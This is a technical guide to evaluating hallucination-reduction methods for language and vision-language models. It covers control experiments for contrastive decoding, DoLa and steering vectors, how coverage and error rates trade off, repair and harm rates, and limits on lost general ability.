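| Method | Lowest access | Decoding rule | Main conflict | Transformers | vLLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few-shot prompting | Text | Any | Longer prompts | Yes | Yes |
| Comparing sampled answers | Text | Sampling | Many answers per question | Yes | Yes |
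| CAD | Full logits | Any, with care in beam search | Second cache, drafting | Built-in equivalent | Custom code |
| VCD | Full logits | Any, with care in beam search | Second cache, drafting | Custom code | Custom code |
| DoLa | Internal states, read | Any, with care in beam search | Early-layer readouts, drafting | Separate repository | Custom code |
| HTDC | Internal states, read | Highest corrected score | Extra branches at some steps | Custom code | Custom code |
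| OPERA | Attention weights, read | Its own beam search | Fused kernels, drafting | Custom code | Custom code |
| Probe | Internal states, read | Any | Large state files, quantisation | PyTorch hooks | Built-in reading tool |
| Steering vector | Internal states, edit | Any | Prefix caching, batching, quantisation | PyTorch hooks | Plug-in |
| ITI in bias terms | Weights | Any | One shift for all requests | Edited model | Edited model, if the code accepts the biases |

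When a method doesn't run on the team's system, the results should list it as "cannot run here" and give the reason, such as "the provider doesn't expose internal states". Leaving the method out would suggest that nobody considered it, and a score of zero would suggest that it ran and failed. A method that needs custom code should have a different entry, with an estimate of the staff time, because the team could still choose to write the code.

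The ranking should include only methods that can run with the deployment's level of access to the model. For a closed model that returns only text, the ranking should compare prompts, retrieval, verification and sampled answers on that model. A team can't tell from ITI's score on an open model how much it would have helped the closed one. A team still choosing between a closed model and an open one should compare complete systems on the same questions, with each system using the best method available to it.

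## Checking that the gain comes from the method

A method may raise the benchmark score of the team's system for a reason other than the one its inventors give. Most methods change several things at once. A contrastive decoder, for example, subtracts a reference prediction, but it usually also discards unlikely tokens and may make the model say yes more often. Any of these changes can raise the score. A control is a run that keeps one of the side effects but leaves out the mechanism that should reduce hallucination, which shows the team how much of the gain remains.

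### The plausibility constraint on its own

Yin, Si and Wang (2025), in *The Mirage of Performance Gains*, ran controls on three contrastive decoders for images. They were VCD, Instruction Contrastive Decoding (ICD) and Self-Introspective Decoding (SID). SID gets its reference prediction by keeping only the image tokens with low attention scores. All three also apply the plausibility constraint, which keeps a token w only if

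p₊(w) ≥ β max p₊

where p₊ is the normal prediction, max p₊ is the probability of its top token, and β is a fraction such as 0.1.

When the model samples its answers, this rule can have the side effect of turning sampling into greedy decoding. In the paper's example, LLaVA-1.5-7B is asked whether a picture contains a cell phone, and it does not. The model gives "No" a probability of 91.2 percent and "Yes" 8.8 percent, so greedy decoding is always correct but sampling is wrong 8.8 percent of the time. At β = 0.1 the cut-off is 9.12 percent, so the rule removes "Yes" without using the reference prediction, and sampling then always gives "No".

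The effect is limited to questions on which the model is already confident. With two possible answers, the constraint removes the less likely one only if its probability is below β/(1 + β), or about 9.1 percent at β = 0.1. If "Yes" had a probability of 20 percent, sampling would still choose it one time in five.

Yin and colleagues tested the constraint alone on POPE questions about pictures from GQA, a collection of photographs with questions. POPE has three sets of questions, which differ in how the absent objects are selected. The random set uses objects drawn at random, the popular set uses the most common objects, and the adversarial set uses objects that often appear alongside those in the picture. The table gives LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy in percent.

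| GQA set | Sampling | Sampling, constraint alone | Sampling, full VCD | Greedy | Greedy, full VCD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 83.8 | 85.4 | 86.6 | 89.4 | 88.0 |
| Popular | 77.3 | 78.6 | 78.7 | 84.0 | 82.5 |
| Adversarial | 75.1 | 76.3 | 76.4 | 80.9 | 78.0 |

The constraint alone produces 1.6 of VCD's 2.8-point gain on the random set and nearly all of its gain on the other two. It produces about 70 percent of VCD's average gain across three models and all three GQA sets. Yin and colleagues write that the constraint accounts for nearly all of the gain, which is more accurate for some of these sets than for others.

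The greedy columns matter more to a team choosing a method. Greedy decoding of the unmodified model beats sampling with VCD by 2.8 to 5.3 points. With greedy decoding, VCD lowers accuracy on all three sets. There is little reason to sample on a yes-or-no question, since it has one right answer. A gain over a sampled baseline may therefore only show that the baseline used the wrong decoding rule.

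The constraint also did better than full VCD on captions. With sampling, 23.2 percent of captions contained an invented object. The constraint alone lowered this to 22.4 percent, while VCD raised it to 25.8 and SID to 25.2.

### A shift towards "Yes"

Under greedy decoding, VCD can no longer benefit from correcting random choices, but it still improves accuracy on some POPE sets. On the random set built from COCO, it raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy from 87.1 to 88.6 percent. The share of questions that the model answered with "Yes" also rose, from 39.2 to 46.4 percent.

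Half of POPE's questions are about objects that are present, so these two numbers are enough to work out where the gain came from. The true positive rate is the share of present objects for which the model says yes, and the false positive rate is the share of absent objects for which it does. With accuracy A and Yes rate Y, both as fractions,

true positive rate = A + Y − 0.5

false positive rate = Y − A + 0.5.

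The table applies these formulas to the greedy results. The last method in each group is a simple rule that Yin and colleagues wrote as a control. It answers "Yes" whenever the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" are close.

| Set | Method | Accuracy (%) | Yes rate (%) | True positives (%) | False positives (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO random | Unmodified | 87.1 | 39.2 | 76.3 | 2.1 |
| | VCD | 88.6 | 46.4 | 85.0 | 7.8 |
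| | Favour "Yes" | 89.6 | 44.2 | 83.8 | 4.6 |
| GQA adversarial | Unmodified | 80.9 | 54.0 | 84.9 | 23.1 |
| | VCD | 78.0 | 63.3 | 91.3 | 35.3 |
| | Favour "Yes" | 76.4 | 65.9 | 92.3 | 39.5 |

POPE was built to detect false positives, and on the COCO set VCD made them almost four times as common. Accuracy still rose, because the unmodified model answered "No" too often and the extra "Yes" answers recovered many objects it had missed. On the GQA set, the unmodified model already answered "Yes" slightly too often, so the same shift toward "Yes" lowered accuracy.

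The rule that favours "Yes" beat VCD on the COCO set, although it adds no information about the picture. With the 13-billion-parameter version of the model, adding the biased instruction "Answer Yes if possible" to the prompt also raised accuracy on this set, from 86.7 to 90.2 percent, compared with 89.2 percent for VCD.

The shift comes from the noised picture. Noise hides objects, so the model tends to say they aren't there. On the COCO set it answered "Yes" to only 28.2 percent of questions about the noised pictures. Subtracting a prediction that leans towards "No" pushes the result towards "Yes". This effect differs from VCD's stated purpose, which is to remove learned associations. In another of the paper's examples, the model wrongly counts four uncut fruits. As the noise grows, it counts three, then two, then none. The noise lowers the count instead of exaggerating the mistake, and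 the answer after VCD is still four.

A team can check for answer bias by moving the unmodified model's threshold for "Yes" until its Yes rate matches the method's, then comparing accuracy. It could also compute the AUC from the probability of "Yes", since AUC doesn't depend on the threshold.

### Measuring the contrast itself

The benchmark *CONCOR*, from November 2026, avoids both side effects by measuring the subtraction before the software chooses an answer. For each candidate w, it takes the difference between the two logits:

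Δ(w) = normal logit of w − reference logit of w.

The Contrastive Grounding Margin is the average Δ of the objects in the picture minus the average Δ of the absent objects. Suppose a picture contains a cat and no dog. If the reference logit is 2 below the normal logit for "cat" and 0.5 below it for "dog", the margin is 1.5. The decoder then adds 1.5α to the cat's lead over the dog. A negative margin would raise the dog's score relative to the cat's. The positive-margin rate is the share of questions with a margin above zero.

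The main test has 2,000 COCO pictures, each with a five-option question that lists one object in the picture and four absent ones. Two of the absent objects often occur with those in the picture, one rarely does, and the last is chosen at random. The benchmark reads the logits before any filtering, so the plausibility constraint cannot affect the margin. The options have letters instead of "Yes" and "No", so a tendency to agree can't improve the result, and each question appears five times with the options rotated, which averages out a preference for any letter. The benchmark compares all the options at the first position of the answer, so no earlier answer text can influence the comparison.

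The results are for LLaVA-1.5-7B. Attentional Vision Calibration (AvisC) creates its reference by keeping the image tokens with unusually high attention scores and blanking the rest. The last column shows accuracy on the same test with α raised from 1 to 3.

| Method | Mean margin | Positive-margin rate (%) | Accuracy (%) | Errors corrected | New errors | Accuracy at α = 3 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
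| Unmodified | – | – | 71.1 | – | – | 71.1 |
| VCD | −0.029 | 41.6 | 69.2 | 62 | 100 | 63.3 |
| ICD | 0.393 | 93.6 | 77.5 | 135 | 8 | 83.2 |
| SID | 1.279 | 74.7 | 81.5 | 288 | 81 | 77.2 |
| AvisC | 3.254 | 98.3 | 83.1 | 255 | 15 | 87.2 |

VCD's subtraction favoured the wrong objects on most questions. SID made large corrections, but they were in the wrong direction on a quarter of questions, so tripling the correction strength (α) reduced its accuracy. ICD's corrections were much smaller but nearly always in the right direction, and its accuracy improved with the same increase. A team could use the positive-margin rate, the share of questions on which the correction is in the right direction, to judge whether a higher α is worth trying.

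The four methods ranked in the same order by margin on two other image collections, and also after the researchers deleted up to 20 percent of the object labels to imitate careless annotation. But a method's result can reverse on another model. With InstructBLIP-13B, ICD's margin was positive on only 5.6 percent of the single-answer questions, and accuracy fell from 21.8 to 12.8 percent.

*CONCOR* also reports POPE results for LLaVA-1.5-7B on 9,000 COCO questions, with sampling. AvisC raised the true positive rate from 74.4 to 76.0 percent and cut the false positive rate from 8.1 to 7.0 percent. SID raised the true positive rate further, to 78.3 percent, but also raised the false positive rate to 8.9 percent. Ranking by accuracy would put SID ahead of AvisC, at 84.7 percent against 84.5, even though SID leads to more false reports of objects that aren't in the image.

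### Where the two papers agree and differ

Both papers find that VCD's contrast doesn't reliably correct hallucination, that POPE accuracy can rise simply because answers shift towards "Yes", and that the plausibility constraint raises scores by itself. In *CONCOR*, turning on the constraint improved captions and yes-or-no answers for all four methods, even though their reference predictions were unchanged.

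The two papers differ over how widely the criticism applies. Yin and colleagues conclude that contrastive decoding as a whole doesn't mitigate hallucination and that its gains are unrelated to that goal. However, they didn't test AvisC, and the positive margins of ICD and SID suggest that some references do favour the right object. The papers also report opposite results for SID's captions. Yin and colleagues found more captions with invented objects on CHAIR, while *CONCOR* reports fewer hallucinated responses on AMBER, 39.0 percent against 46.4 percent for the unmodified model. The benchmarks and sampling settings differ, so the conflict may not come from the method.

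*CONCOR* doesn't settle the question, however, because it measured accuracy only with sampling and never ran the unmodified model greedily. AvisC's pattern on POPE, more true positives and fewer false ones, is also what one would expect from less random sampling. Averaged over the same three COCO sets, the figures from Yin and colleagues look like this:

| LLaVA-1.5-7B on COCO | True positives (%) | False positives (%) | Accuracy (%) |
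|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 73.4 | 9.3 | 82.1 |
| Sampling, constraint alone | 75.2 | 7.6 | 83.8 |
| Greedy | 76.2 | 5.2 | 85.5 |

The constraint produces the AvisC pattern without any contrast, and plain greedy decoding does better than AvisC on all three measures. The comparison is approximate because the two papers used different code and their sampled baselines differ by a point. Even so, a greedy run is needed before crediting AvisC's gain to its reference.

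The margin has a related weakness. Subtracting a flat reference, which gives every candidate the same logit, adds no knowledge about the picture. The margin would still be positive on most questions, because it would equal the lead that the right object already has over the average wrong one. The decoder would only multiply every logit by 1 + α. This is the same as sampling at a temperature of 1/(1 + α), where a lower temperature makes the choice less random. Accuracy would rise with α under sampling, as it did for AvisC, but greedy answers wouldn't change.

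A flat reference can't explain all the results. SID's reference sometimes raised a wrong object's score enough to overturn a right answer, so it clearly contains information, some of it harmful. VCD's negative margin is also a real failure. For AvisC, whose reference discards most of the picture, sampling less randomly could account for part of the gain. Running the same 2,000 questions with greedy decoding would show how much.

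Good corrections at a single position also don't guarantee good captions. AvisC had the largest margin, yet 48.0 percent of its AMBER descriptions contained a hallucination, slightly more than the baseline's 46.4 percent. A contrastive decoder changes every word, including words that name no object, and these affect what comes next. *CONCOR* gave the unmodified model two openings for 120 pictures, one neutral and one full of colours and adjectives, neither of which added any objects. Among continuations of equal length, 31.7 percent contained an invented object after the descriptive opening, compared with 20.0 percent after the neutral one. The share of mentioned objects that were false barely moved, from 23.7 to 24.1 percent. The model had mainly named more objects, which gave it more chances to be wrong.

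### DoLa's scoring error

Sometimes the evaluation code produces the gain. Chuang and colleagues reported that DoLa's layer contrast raised LLaMA-7B's MC2 score on TruthfulQA from 0.41 to 0.64. MC2 is the share of the probability across all listed answers to a question that a model gives to the true ones. Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) recalculated the score in *Steering off Course* and got 0.52.

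The software scores each listed answer by adding the log-probabilities of its tokens. DoLa's contrast is the difference between two log-probabilities, and it must be normalised with a softmax to become a log-probability. The original evaluation omitted this step. Da Silva and colleagues found that the raw values were all positive, so every additional token raised an answer's total. In TruthfulQA the right answer is sometimes the longest one, and DoLa got some of these questions right only because of the error.

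In an invented example, a true answer has ten tokens, a false one has four, and each token has a raw contrast value of 0.5. The totals are 5 and 2, which gives the true answer e⁵/(e⁵ + e²), or 95 percent of the probability. Normalising subtracts a constant from every candidate token's value at each step. If this constant is always 1, each token in the two answers scores −0.5, the totals become −5 and −2, and the true answer gets only 5 percent. Normalisation doesn't remove the influence of length, because summed log-probabilities usually favour short answers, but it does ensure that DoLa and the unmodified model are scored by the same rule.

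Da Silva and colleagues confirmed the cause with a control without layer contrast. They shifted LLaMA-7B's ordinary logits so that none was negative, added 20 to each, and left out the softmax. The model scored 0.62, the same as in their own run of DoLa without the softmax.

The corrected 0.52 is still well above the baseline, but it comes from the most favourable settings, with the plausibility constraint switched off. With the cut-off of 0.1 that Chuang and colleagues used, the score was 0.44. The share of questions on which the best true answer ranks first, a stricter measure, rose from 25.7 to 31.8 percent without the constraint but was 25.5 percent with it. The constraint penalises answers heavily in this kind of test because a single discarded token gives the whole answer a probability of zero.

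DoLa also gives no gain on most later models. The table gives MC2 with normalised scores and the best settings found for each model.

| Model | Unmodified | DoLa |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.41 | 0.52 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.37 | 0.52 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| OLMo 7B | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.56 | 0.56 |
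| Qwen 2 72B | 0.63 | 0.46 |

The tenth model was Qwen 2 7B, whose baseline is 0.58 in one of the paper's tables and 0.49 in another, so the direction of its change is unclear. Pythia is the only later model with a clear gain on MC2, but its FACTOR score fell from 51 to 48 percent. LLaMA-7B's FACTOR score rose from 58 to 63 percent, and no other model's changed by more than about a point.

Da Silva and colleagues suggest a reason, based on tracking the probabilities of true and false answers through the layers. In many models, both stay low through the early layers and then jump at the same late layer, so an early layer doesn't separate true answers from false ones and works much like a flat reference. DoLa gives both of its predictions a weight of 1, so subtracting a flat reference leaves the model's normal scores unchanged. This would explain why so many rows in the table have two identical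 numbers.

### Control directions for steering

Adding any vector to a model's internal states disturbs its output, and the disturbance alone could change a score. Li and colleagues checked this for ITI by shifting the same attention heads of LLaMA-7B in a random direction. The main TruthfulQA score was 31.2 percent with the random direction, 30.5 percent for the unmodified model and 42.3 percent with the learned direction.

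The random shift was much weaker than the learned one, so these numbers don't establish that the learned direction is essential. KL divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities has moved from another, was 0.02 for next-token predictions with the random direction and 0.27 with the learned one. ITI sets the size of its shifts in standard deviations, so a random shift may be smaller because the internal states may vary little along that direction. The control therefore rules out a small disturbance as the cause of the gain, but not a disturbance as large as ITI's own.

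A fairer control vector matches the real vector in size, measured by either its length or its effect on the output. Raj tested both kinds of control, along with a control for the labels, at 109 steering settings across four models and seven behaviours. Raj used 20 vectors of each kind at each setting.

| Control vector | How to build it | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Random, equal length | Draw a random direction and scale it to the length of the real vector | Any push of this length would work |
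| Shuffled labels | Swap the two answers in each labelled pair with probability one half, then average as usual | The examples or the procedure would work without correct labels |
| Random, equal disruption | Adjust a random direction's strength until it changes predictions on unrelated prompts as much as the real vector does | Any equally large disturbance of the output would work |

The real vectors moved the probability of the intended option by 12.4 percentage points on average. No control moved it by more than 1.4 points on average in any of the four models. For the third control, Raj measured disruption by KL divergence on 48 prompts about the other six behaviours and accepted a match within 10 percent.

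Individual control vectors, especially shuffled ones, vary more than their averages show. The real vector beat the 97.5th percentile of its shuffled controls in only 72.5 percent of settings overall, and in 53.1 percent for Llama 3.1. Random swaps rarely cancel out exactly, so a shuffled vector usually keeps some of the real direction or its opposite, and scaling it to full length magnifies that remainder. A team that tests only one shuffled vector could therefore get a large effect in either direction by chance. Twenty shuffled vectors are enough to roughly show the variation, though Raj treats the percentiles as descriptive, not as a significance test.

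These controls cover two-option questions, and hallucination is only one of the seven behaviours. Steering did not work as intended in free-form answers. GPT-5.6 Sol, a language model, graded those answers for hallucination from 0 to 4, and the average rose from 1.86 without steering to about 2.08 whether the vector was added or subtracted. If the vector controlled hallucination, adding and subtracting it should have had opposite effects. Both made the answers worse, so general disruption is the more likely explanation. Reversing the sign is a good first control because it needs no new labels or vectors.

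### The minimum controls

Every comparison should include the unmodified model with greedy decoding, and also with the method's own decoding rule if it differs. It should also report how many wrong answers the method corrected and how many right answers it made wrong, since a net gain can hide many new errors. Further controls depend on the kind of method. Those for steering and contrast follow from the experiments above, and the others apply the same reasoning to methods that these papers didn't test.

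| Kind of method | Minimum further controls |
|---|---|
| Contrast with a second pass (VCD, CAD) | The plausibility constraint alone; the contrast without the constraint; sampling at a temperature of 1/(1 + α); for yes-or-no tests, the unmodified model at the same Yes rate |
| Layer contrast (DoLa) | Normalised scores; results with and without the constraint; a second model from another family |
| Steering (ITI, contrastive activation addition) | The opposite sign; random vectors of equal length and of equal disruption; vectors from shuffled labels |
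| Selective methods (HTDC, MHSA) | The same correction at randomly chosen points, equally often |
| Probes that decide when to decline | Declining equally often by the model's own token confidence; a probe trained on shuffled labels |
| Few-shot prompting | As many examples on an unrelated subject; the same questions with false answers |
| Retrieval | An unrelated page of the same length |
| Checking and rewriting a draft | A second draft with the same token budget but no evidence or checking questions |

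Most of these runs reuse the test questions and need no new labels. The steering controls take the most computation. Testing 20 vectors of each of the three kinds on 300 questions means scoring 18,000 questions, about half as many as in Raj's search for the best layer. A team with less time could use five vectors of each kind and report the range.

A control that matches the full method may also be the better system to deploy, because it can require less computation. Greedy decoding and the plausibility constraint don't need a second forward pass or a second cache, and changing the threshold for "Yes" adds no computation per answer.

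## Measuring what is lost in informativeness and general ability

A method can pass all of these controls and still reduce errors mainly by making the model generate fewer claims. It may also make the model worse at tasks outside the hallucination benchmark.

*Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) compares three ways of repairing 916 answers written from retrieved documents. The first could only delete text, the second could also use extracted text, and the third could also write new text. With Qwen as the judge, about 94 percent of the original answers contained a hallucination. Rewriting lowered this to 65 percent, extraction to 62 and deletion alone to 54. Deletion also had the lowest rate with two other models as judges. Deletion therefore scores best on error rate, even though a reader may need the corrected sentence. In one example, rewriting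 fixed a wrong section name and kept the instruction readable.

### Coverage and two error rates

Coverage, C, is the share of submitted questions that a system answers instead of declining, and R is the share of those answers that are wrong. Huang distinguishes R from the error rate per submitted question, C × R. The two error rates can rank systems in opposite orders, as in this invented test of 1,000 questions.

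| System | Right | Wrong | Declined | C | R | C × R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 720 | 180 | 100 | 90% | 20% | 18% |
| B | 375 | 125 | 500 | 50% | 25% | 12.5% |

System B gives fewer wrong answers in total than System A, but its answers are less reliable. Its C × R is lower only because it declines half the questions, and a system that declined every question would get the best possible score, zero.

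The choice between A and B depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. A system's value can be scored by adding 1 for each right answer and subtracting λ for each wrong one. A gives 345 more right answers than B and 55 more wrong ones, so A is the better system unless λ is above about 6.3.

A team can also compare the systems at equal coverage by making A decline the 400 answers it is least confident about. If 130 of those were wrong, A would have 50 errors in 500 answers, compared with 125 for B. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) recommends plotting the whole curve of usefulness against error, because many methods claimed to reduce hallucination only move a model along its existing curve, for example by making it refuse more often. A method improves on the unmodified model only if it gives more useful answers at the same error rate.

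Evaluations of long answers need to count claims as well as questions. In Huang's example, a document gives an event's location but not its date. A system that states the location and withholds the date is more useful than one that declines to answer, but a refusal rate for whole answers doesn't measure this difference.

### Repairs and harms

Two rates separate a method's corrections from its new errors. The repair rate is the share of originally wrong answers that the method makes right, and the harm rate is the share of originally right answers that it makes wrong. Both require running the same questions with and without the method. With b repaired answers and c harmed ones,

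repair rate = b / (answers wrong without the method)

harm rate = c / (answers right without the method).

Suppose the unmodified model answers 600 of 1,000 questions correctly. One method repairs 60 wrong answers and harms 10 correct ones, while another repairs 150 and harms 100. Both raise accuracy from 60 to 65 percent, but their harm rates, the share of originally correct answers that become wrong, are 1.7 and 16.7 percent.

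Harm matters more as the underlying model improves, because there are more right answers to turn wrong. If both methods kept the same rates on a model that was right 90 percent of the time, the first would leave accuracy unchanged and the second would lower it by about 11 points.

The counts of corrected and new errors in *CONCOR* give these rates for four contrastive decoders. The unmodified model answered about 1,422 of the 2,000 questions correctly.

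| Method | Repair rate (%) | Harm rate (%) | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCD | 10.7 | 7.0 | −1.9 |
| ICD | 23.4 | 0.6 | +6.4 |
| SID | 49.8 | 5.7 | +10.4 |
| AvisC | 44.1 | 1.1 | +12.0 |

SID corrected the most errors, but AvisC gained more overall because it turned about a fifth as many right answers wrong. When a system samples its answers, some will change by chance, so a team should also run the unmodified model twice and calculate the rates of corrected and newly wrong answers between those runs.

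If the system can decline to answer, the team also needs to count how many right answers and how many wrong answers became refusals. Otherwise, a method that replaces right answers with "I don't know" may appear harmless.

Systems that check and rewrite a draft can do harm in less obvious ways. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) describes a system that rewrites claims until its verifier no longer rejects them. The 160 audited cases included 59 true hallucinations. The system corrected 38 of these cleanly, narrowed the claim in eight and introduced new harm in four. The final answers still contained 76 claims that the verifier had rejected, and 27 of these had been correct before the system rewrote them. An evaluation that scored only the first drafts would miss this damage.

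A rewrite can also lose the point of the original answer. Huang compares RARR with EFEC, a trained editor, using the same drafts and evidence. On Natural Questions, EFEC raised the score for how well sources supported the text by 12.9 points, and RARR raised it by 8.0. But EFEC preserved the draft's intent in only 16 percent of cases, compared with 90 percent for RARR.

### DoLa on LLaMA-33B

DoLa's results on LLaMA-33B show how a combined score can rise while false answers become more common. Chuang and colleagues used TruthfulQA's standard prompt, which suggests "I have no comment" as a fallback answer. The judge counted that answer as true but uninformative. Their table also includes an older form of contrastive decoding, which subtracts the predictions of a smaller model, here LLaMA-7B. All figures are percentages.

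| Decoding | True | Informative | Joint score | "No comment" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 62.5 | 69.0 | 31.7 | 38.1 |
| DoLa | 56.4 | 92.4 | 49.1 | 8.2 |
| Contrast with LLaMA-7B | 81.5 | 45.0 | 36.7 | 62.7 |

DoLa raised the joint score by 17.4 points but lowered truthfulness by 6.1. The unmodified model often declined to answer, and DoLa made it answer. For example, when asked about the effects of red shoes, the unmodified model replied that it had no comment. With DoLa, it answered that red shoes make it more difficult to hide, which the judge marked as false.

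If we count informative replies as answered questions, we can calculate C, R and C × R. The unmodified model gave informative but false answers to 37.3 percent of questions, and R, the share of its informative answers that were false, was 54 percent. DoLa's informative answers were more reliable, with an R of 47 percent, but it gave more false ones overall, to 43.3 percent of questions. By the value formula above, DoLa is the better choice unless the harm of a false answer is more than about 2.9 times the value of a true, informative one.

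The joint score for the contrast with LLaMA-7B is not comparable with the other two because it equals the product of the true and informative rates, while the others fit the direct count described earlier. In the other two rows, nearly all uninformative replies were true. If that also holds here, a direct count would give about 26.5 percent, which is below the unmodified model's score. Chuang and colleagues suspect that LLaMA-33B follows the instruction to say "I have no comment" better than LLaMA-7B does, so subtracting the smaller model's predictions makes that reply more likely.

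LLaMA-33B is the exception among the four sizes they tested. On the other three, DoLa raised truthfulness as well as the joint score.

### Damage to ordinary text

Steering can make a model worse at predicting text unrelated to the benchmark. Cross-entropy measures this as the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to each actual next token. Huang notes that when ITI raised LLaMA-7B's main TruthfulQA score to 42.3, cross-entropy on ordinary web text rose from 2.16 to 2.41.

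Perplexity, which is e raised to the cross-entropy, is easier to picture. A perplexity of 10 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among ten tokens. ITI raised perplexity from 8.7 to 11.1, or by 28 percent. Cross-entropy is a convenient early warning because it needs no labels, but it doesn't identify which abilities have suffered.

Factual recall may be one of them. *Hallucinations as Orthogonal Noise* (2026) reports that ITI lowered Llama-3-8B's TriviaQA accuracy from 56.6 to 48.4 percent. ITI had slightly raised LLaMA-7B's TriviaQA score in the earlier transfer test, but that test didn't require the model to write its answers. The newer paper proposes a competing method and may not have used ITI's best settings. Even so, an eight-point loss is large enough that a team using ITI should test the model on open questions before deployment.

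### Six methods on three vision-language models

*Does Playing it Safe Count as Faithfulness?*, from September 2026, tests whether image methods reduce hallucination by making captions less informative. It covers two contrastive decoders (VCD and M3ID), two methods that adjust attention (AGLA and CAAC) and two that change hidden states (CEI and AFTER). Each cell below gives the percentage of captions with an invented object on CHAIR, followed by object recall, the percentage of objects in the image that the caption mentions.

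| Method | LLaVA-NeXT | LLaVA-1.5 | InstructBLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 33.0 / 64.7 | 46.6 / 79.6 | 50.8 / 75.7 |
| VCD | 42.6 / 69.9 | 53.8 / 80.0 | 59.2 / 74.8 |
| M3ID | 40.8 / 65.2 | 56.2 / 82.2 | 69.8 / 74.0 |
| AGLA | 29.6 / 59.4 | 55.2 / 78.2 | 51.0 / 72.4 |
| CAAC | 30.0 / 64.8 | 38.2 / 74.4 | 38.6 / 72.8 |
| CEI | 30.6 / 64.5 | 31.0 / 68.6 | 30.4 / 69.2 |
| AFTER | 25.8 / 62.9 | 39.6 / 76.5 | 30.6 / 69.4 |

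Methods that invented fewer objects usually found fewer real ones too. For LLaVA-NeXT, the correlation between the two is 0.73 on CHAIR, and the correlation between hallucination and the share of objects described is 0.70 on AMBER. Each figure is imprecise because it rests on only seven points. The CHAIR and AMBER correlations are 0.90 and 0.77 for LLaVA-1.5, and 0.79 and 0.20 for InstructBLIP, so the pattern is consistent across models on CHAIR but not on AMBER.

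These correlations don't show that every reduction in hallucination came from saying less. On InstructBLIP, CEI cut the share of captions with an invented object by 20.4 points while recall fell by 6.5 points, which many teams would accept. Caption length is a poor substitute for recall, since AFTER made LLaVA-NeXT's captions longer, from 173 to 216 tokens on average, but they mentioned slightly fewer of the real objects.

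A useful control would be to shorten the unmodified model's captions to several lengths and plot recall against the rate of invented objects. If CEI has higher recall than these shortened captions at the same error rate, it does more than shorten the description. The study doesn't include this control.

It also measures general ability on MMStar, which has 250 questions in each of six categories. For fine-grained perception, 14 of the 18 results got worse and only two improved by more than one point. The average score fell by about 1.5 points. However, the six methods on each model share one baseline, so a lucky baseline run would make all six look worse. No method raised the overall MMStar score on more than one of the three models.

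The largest changes in single categories are hard to interpret. AGLA raised LLaVA-1.5's mathematics score by 6.4 points and lowered its science and technology score by 10.4. The unmodified model scored only 19.6 percent in mathematics and 25.2 percent in science and technology, where guessing among four options would score 25 percent, so it had little measurable ability to lose. With AGLA, its science and technology score was 14.8 percent, well below guessing, which suggests a problem with how the model chose or formatted its answers.

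The study used the methods' default settings and only 7-billion-parameter models. Tuning each method for each model might have reduced the losses, and larger models may respond differently. The unmodified models used greedy decoding, while AGLA's code samples by default, and this difference could explain part of AGLA's losses. AFTER had an advantage on AMBER because its training used that benchmark.

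### A limit on lost ability

A capability budget turns these measurements into a rule for choosing settings. In a four-step protocol, Raj sets the largest acceptable loss at 1, 3 or 5 percentage points and looks for the strongest useful steering within that limit.

1. **Choose the layer.** Use only questions about the target behaviour, as in the layer search described earlier.
2. **Choose the strength.** Run nine strengths, including zero, on three general benchmarks. These are MMLU, ARC-Challenge (school science questions) and HellaSwag (choosing a plausible next sentence). Discard any strength that could exceed the limit, then take the one with the largest effect on the behaviour.
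3. **Freeze the setting.** Change nothing after this point.
4. **Retest.** Measure the behaviour and the three benchmarks on new questions. A setting that fails is reported as a failure, with no second attempt.

Step 2 uses a cautious test. For each benchmark k, Raj calculates the change in accuracy and the lower end of its 95 percent confidence interval, L_k. A strength α is allowed at a limit of ε if

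min_k L_k(α) ≥ −ε.

Suppose the lower ends are −1.4 points on MMLU, −1.2 on ARC-Challenge and −2.1 on HellaSwag. The worst is −2.1, so the strength is allowed under a 3-point limit but not under a 1-point limit. Using the worst benchmark prevents a gain on one from offsetting a loss on another.

Four models, seven behaviours and two directions of steering give 56 cases at each limit. A case passes the retest only if steering still has its effect on the behaviour and the results on all three benchmarks stay within the limit.

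| Limit (points) | Left unsteered | Steered | Survived the retest | Survival among steered cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 | 24 | 9 | 37.5% |
| 3 | 1 | 55 | 40 | 72.7% |
| 5 | 0 | 56 | 43 | 76.8% |

With a limit of 1 point, the behaviour changed as intended in 23 of the 24 steered cases, but only nine, or 16 percent of all 56 cases, stayed within the limit on the benchmarks. Raising the limit to 3 points added 31 cases to those nine, and raising it to 5 added only three more.

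The strict limit probably rejects some harmless settings, as Raj acknowledges. Suppose steering changes the result on a fraction d of 1,500 questions, fixing as many answers as it breaks. The true loss is zero, but the lower end of the interval is roughly −1.96√(d/1,500), which falls below −1 point once d exceeds about 4 percent. With a 3-point limit, d can reach about 35 percent before the setting is rejected. A team that wants a 1-point limit and expects a tenth of the results to change would need about 3,800 questions per benchmark.

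The retest is demanding for a similar reason. A setting that barely passes in step 2 has roughly even odds of passing a second test of the same size, even if the model hasn't changed.

The 4,418 labelled benchmark items used in step 2 count toward the label budget, as in the inventory above. The retest used another 4,172, which count as test questions.

### What the limit doesn't protect

A capability budget covers only the abilities that the team measures. Raj took the settings chosen at the 3-point limit and tested them on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Accuracy fell by 10.24 points on average. The test had only 64 questions, so each was worth about 1.6 points, and only 14 of the 56 individual results clearly showed a loss. Perplexity on Wikipedia text also rose, by 6.6 percent on average. Despite the small test, the average drop in accuracy is a strong reason to include mathematics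 among the protected benchmarks if users need it.

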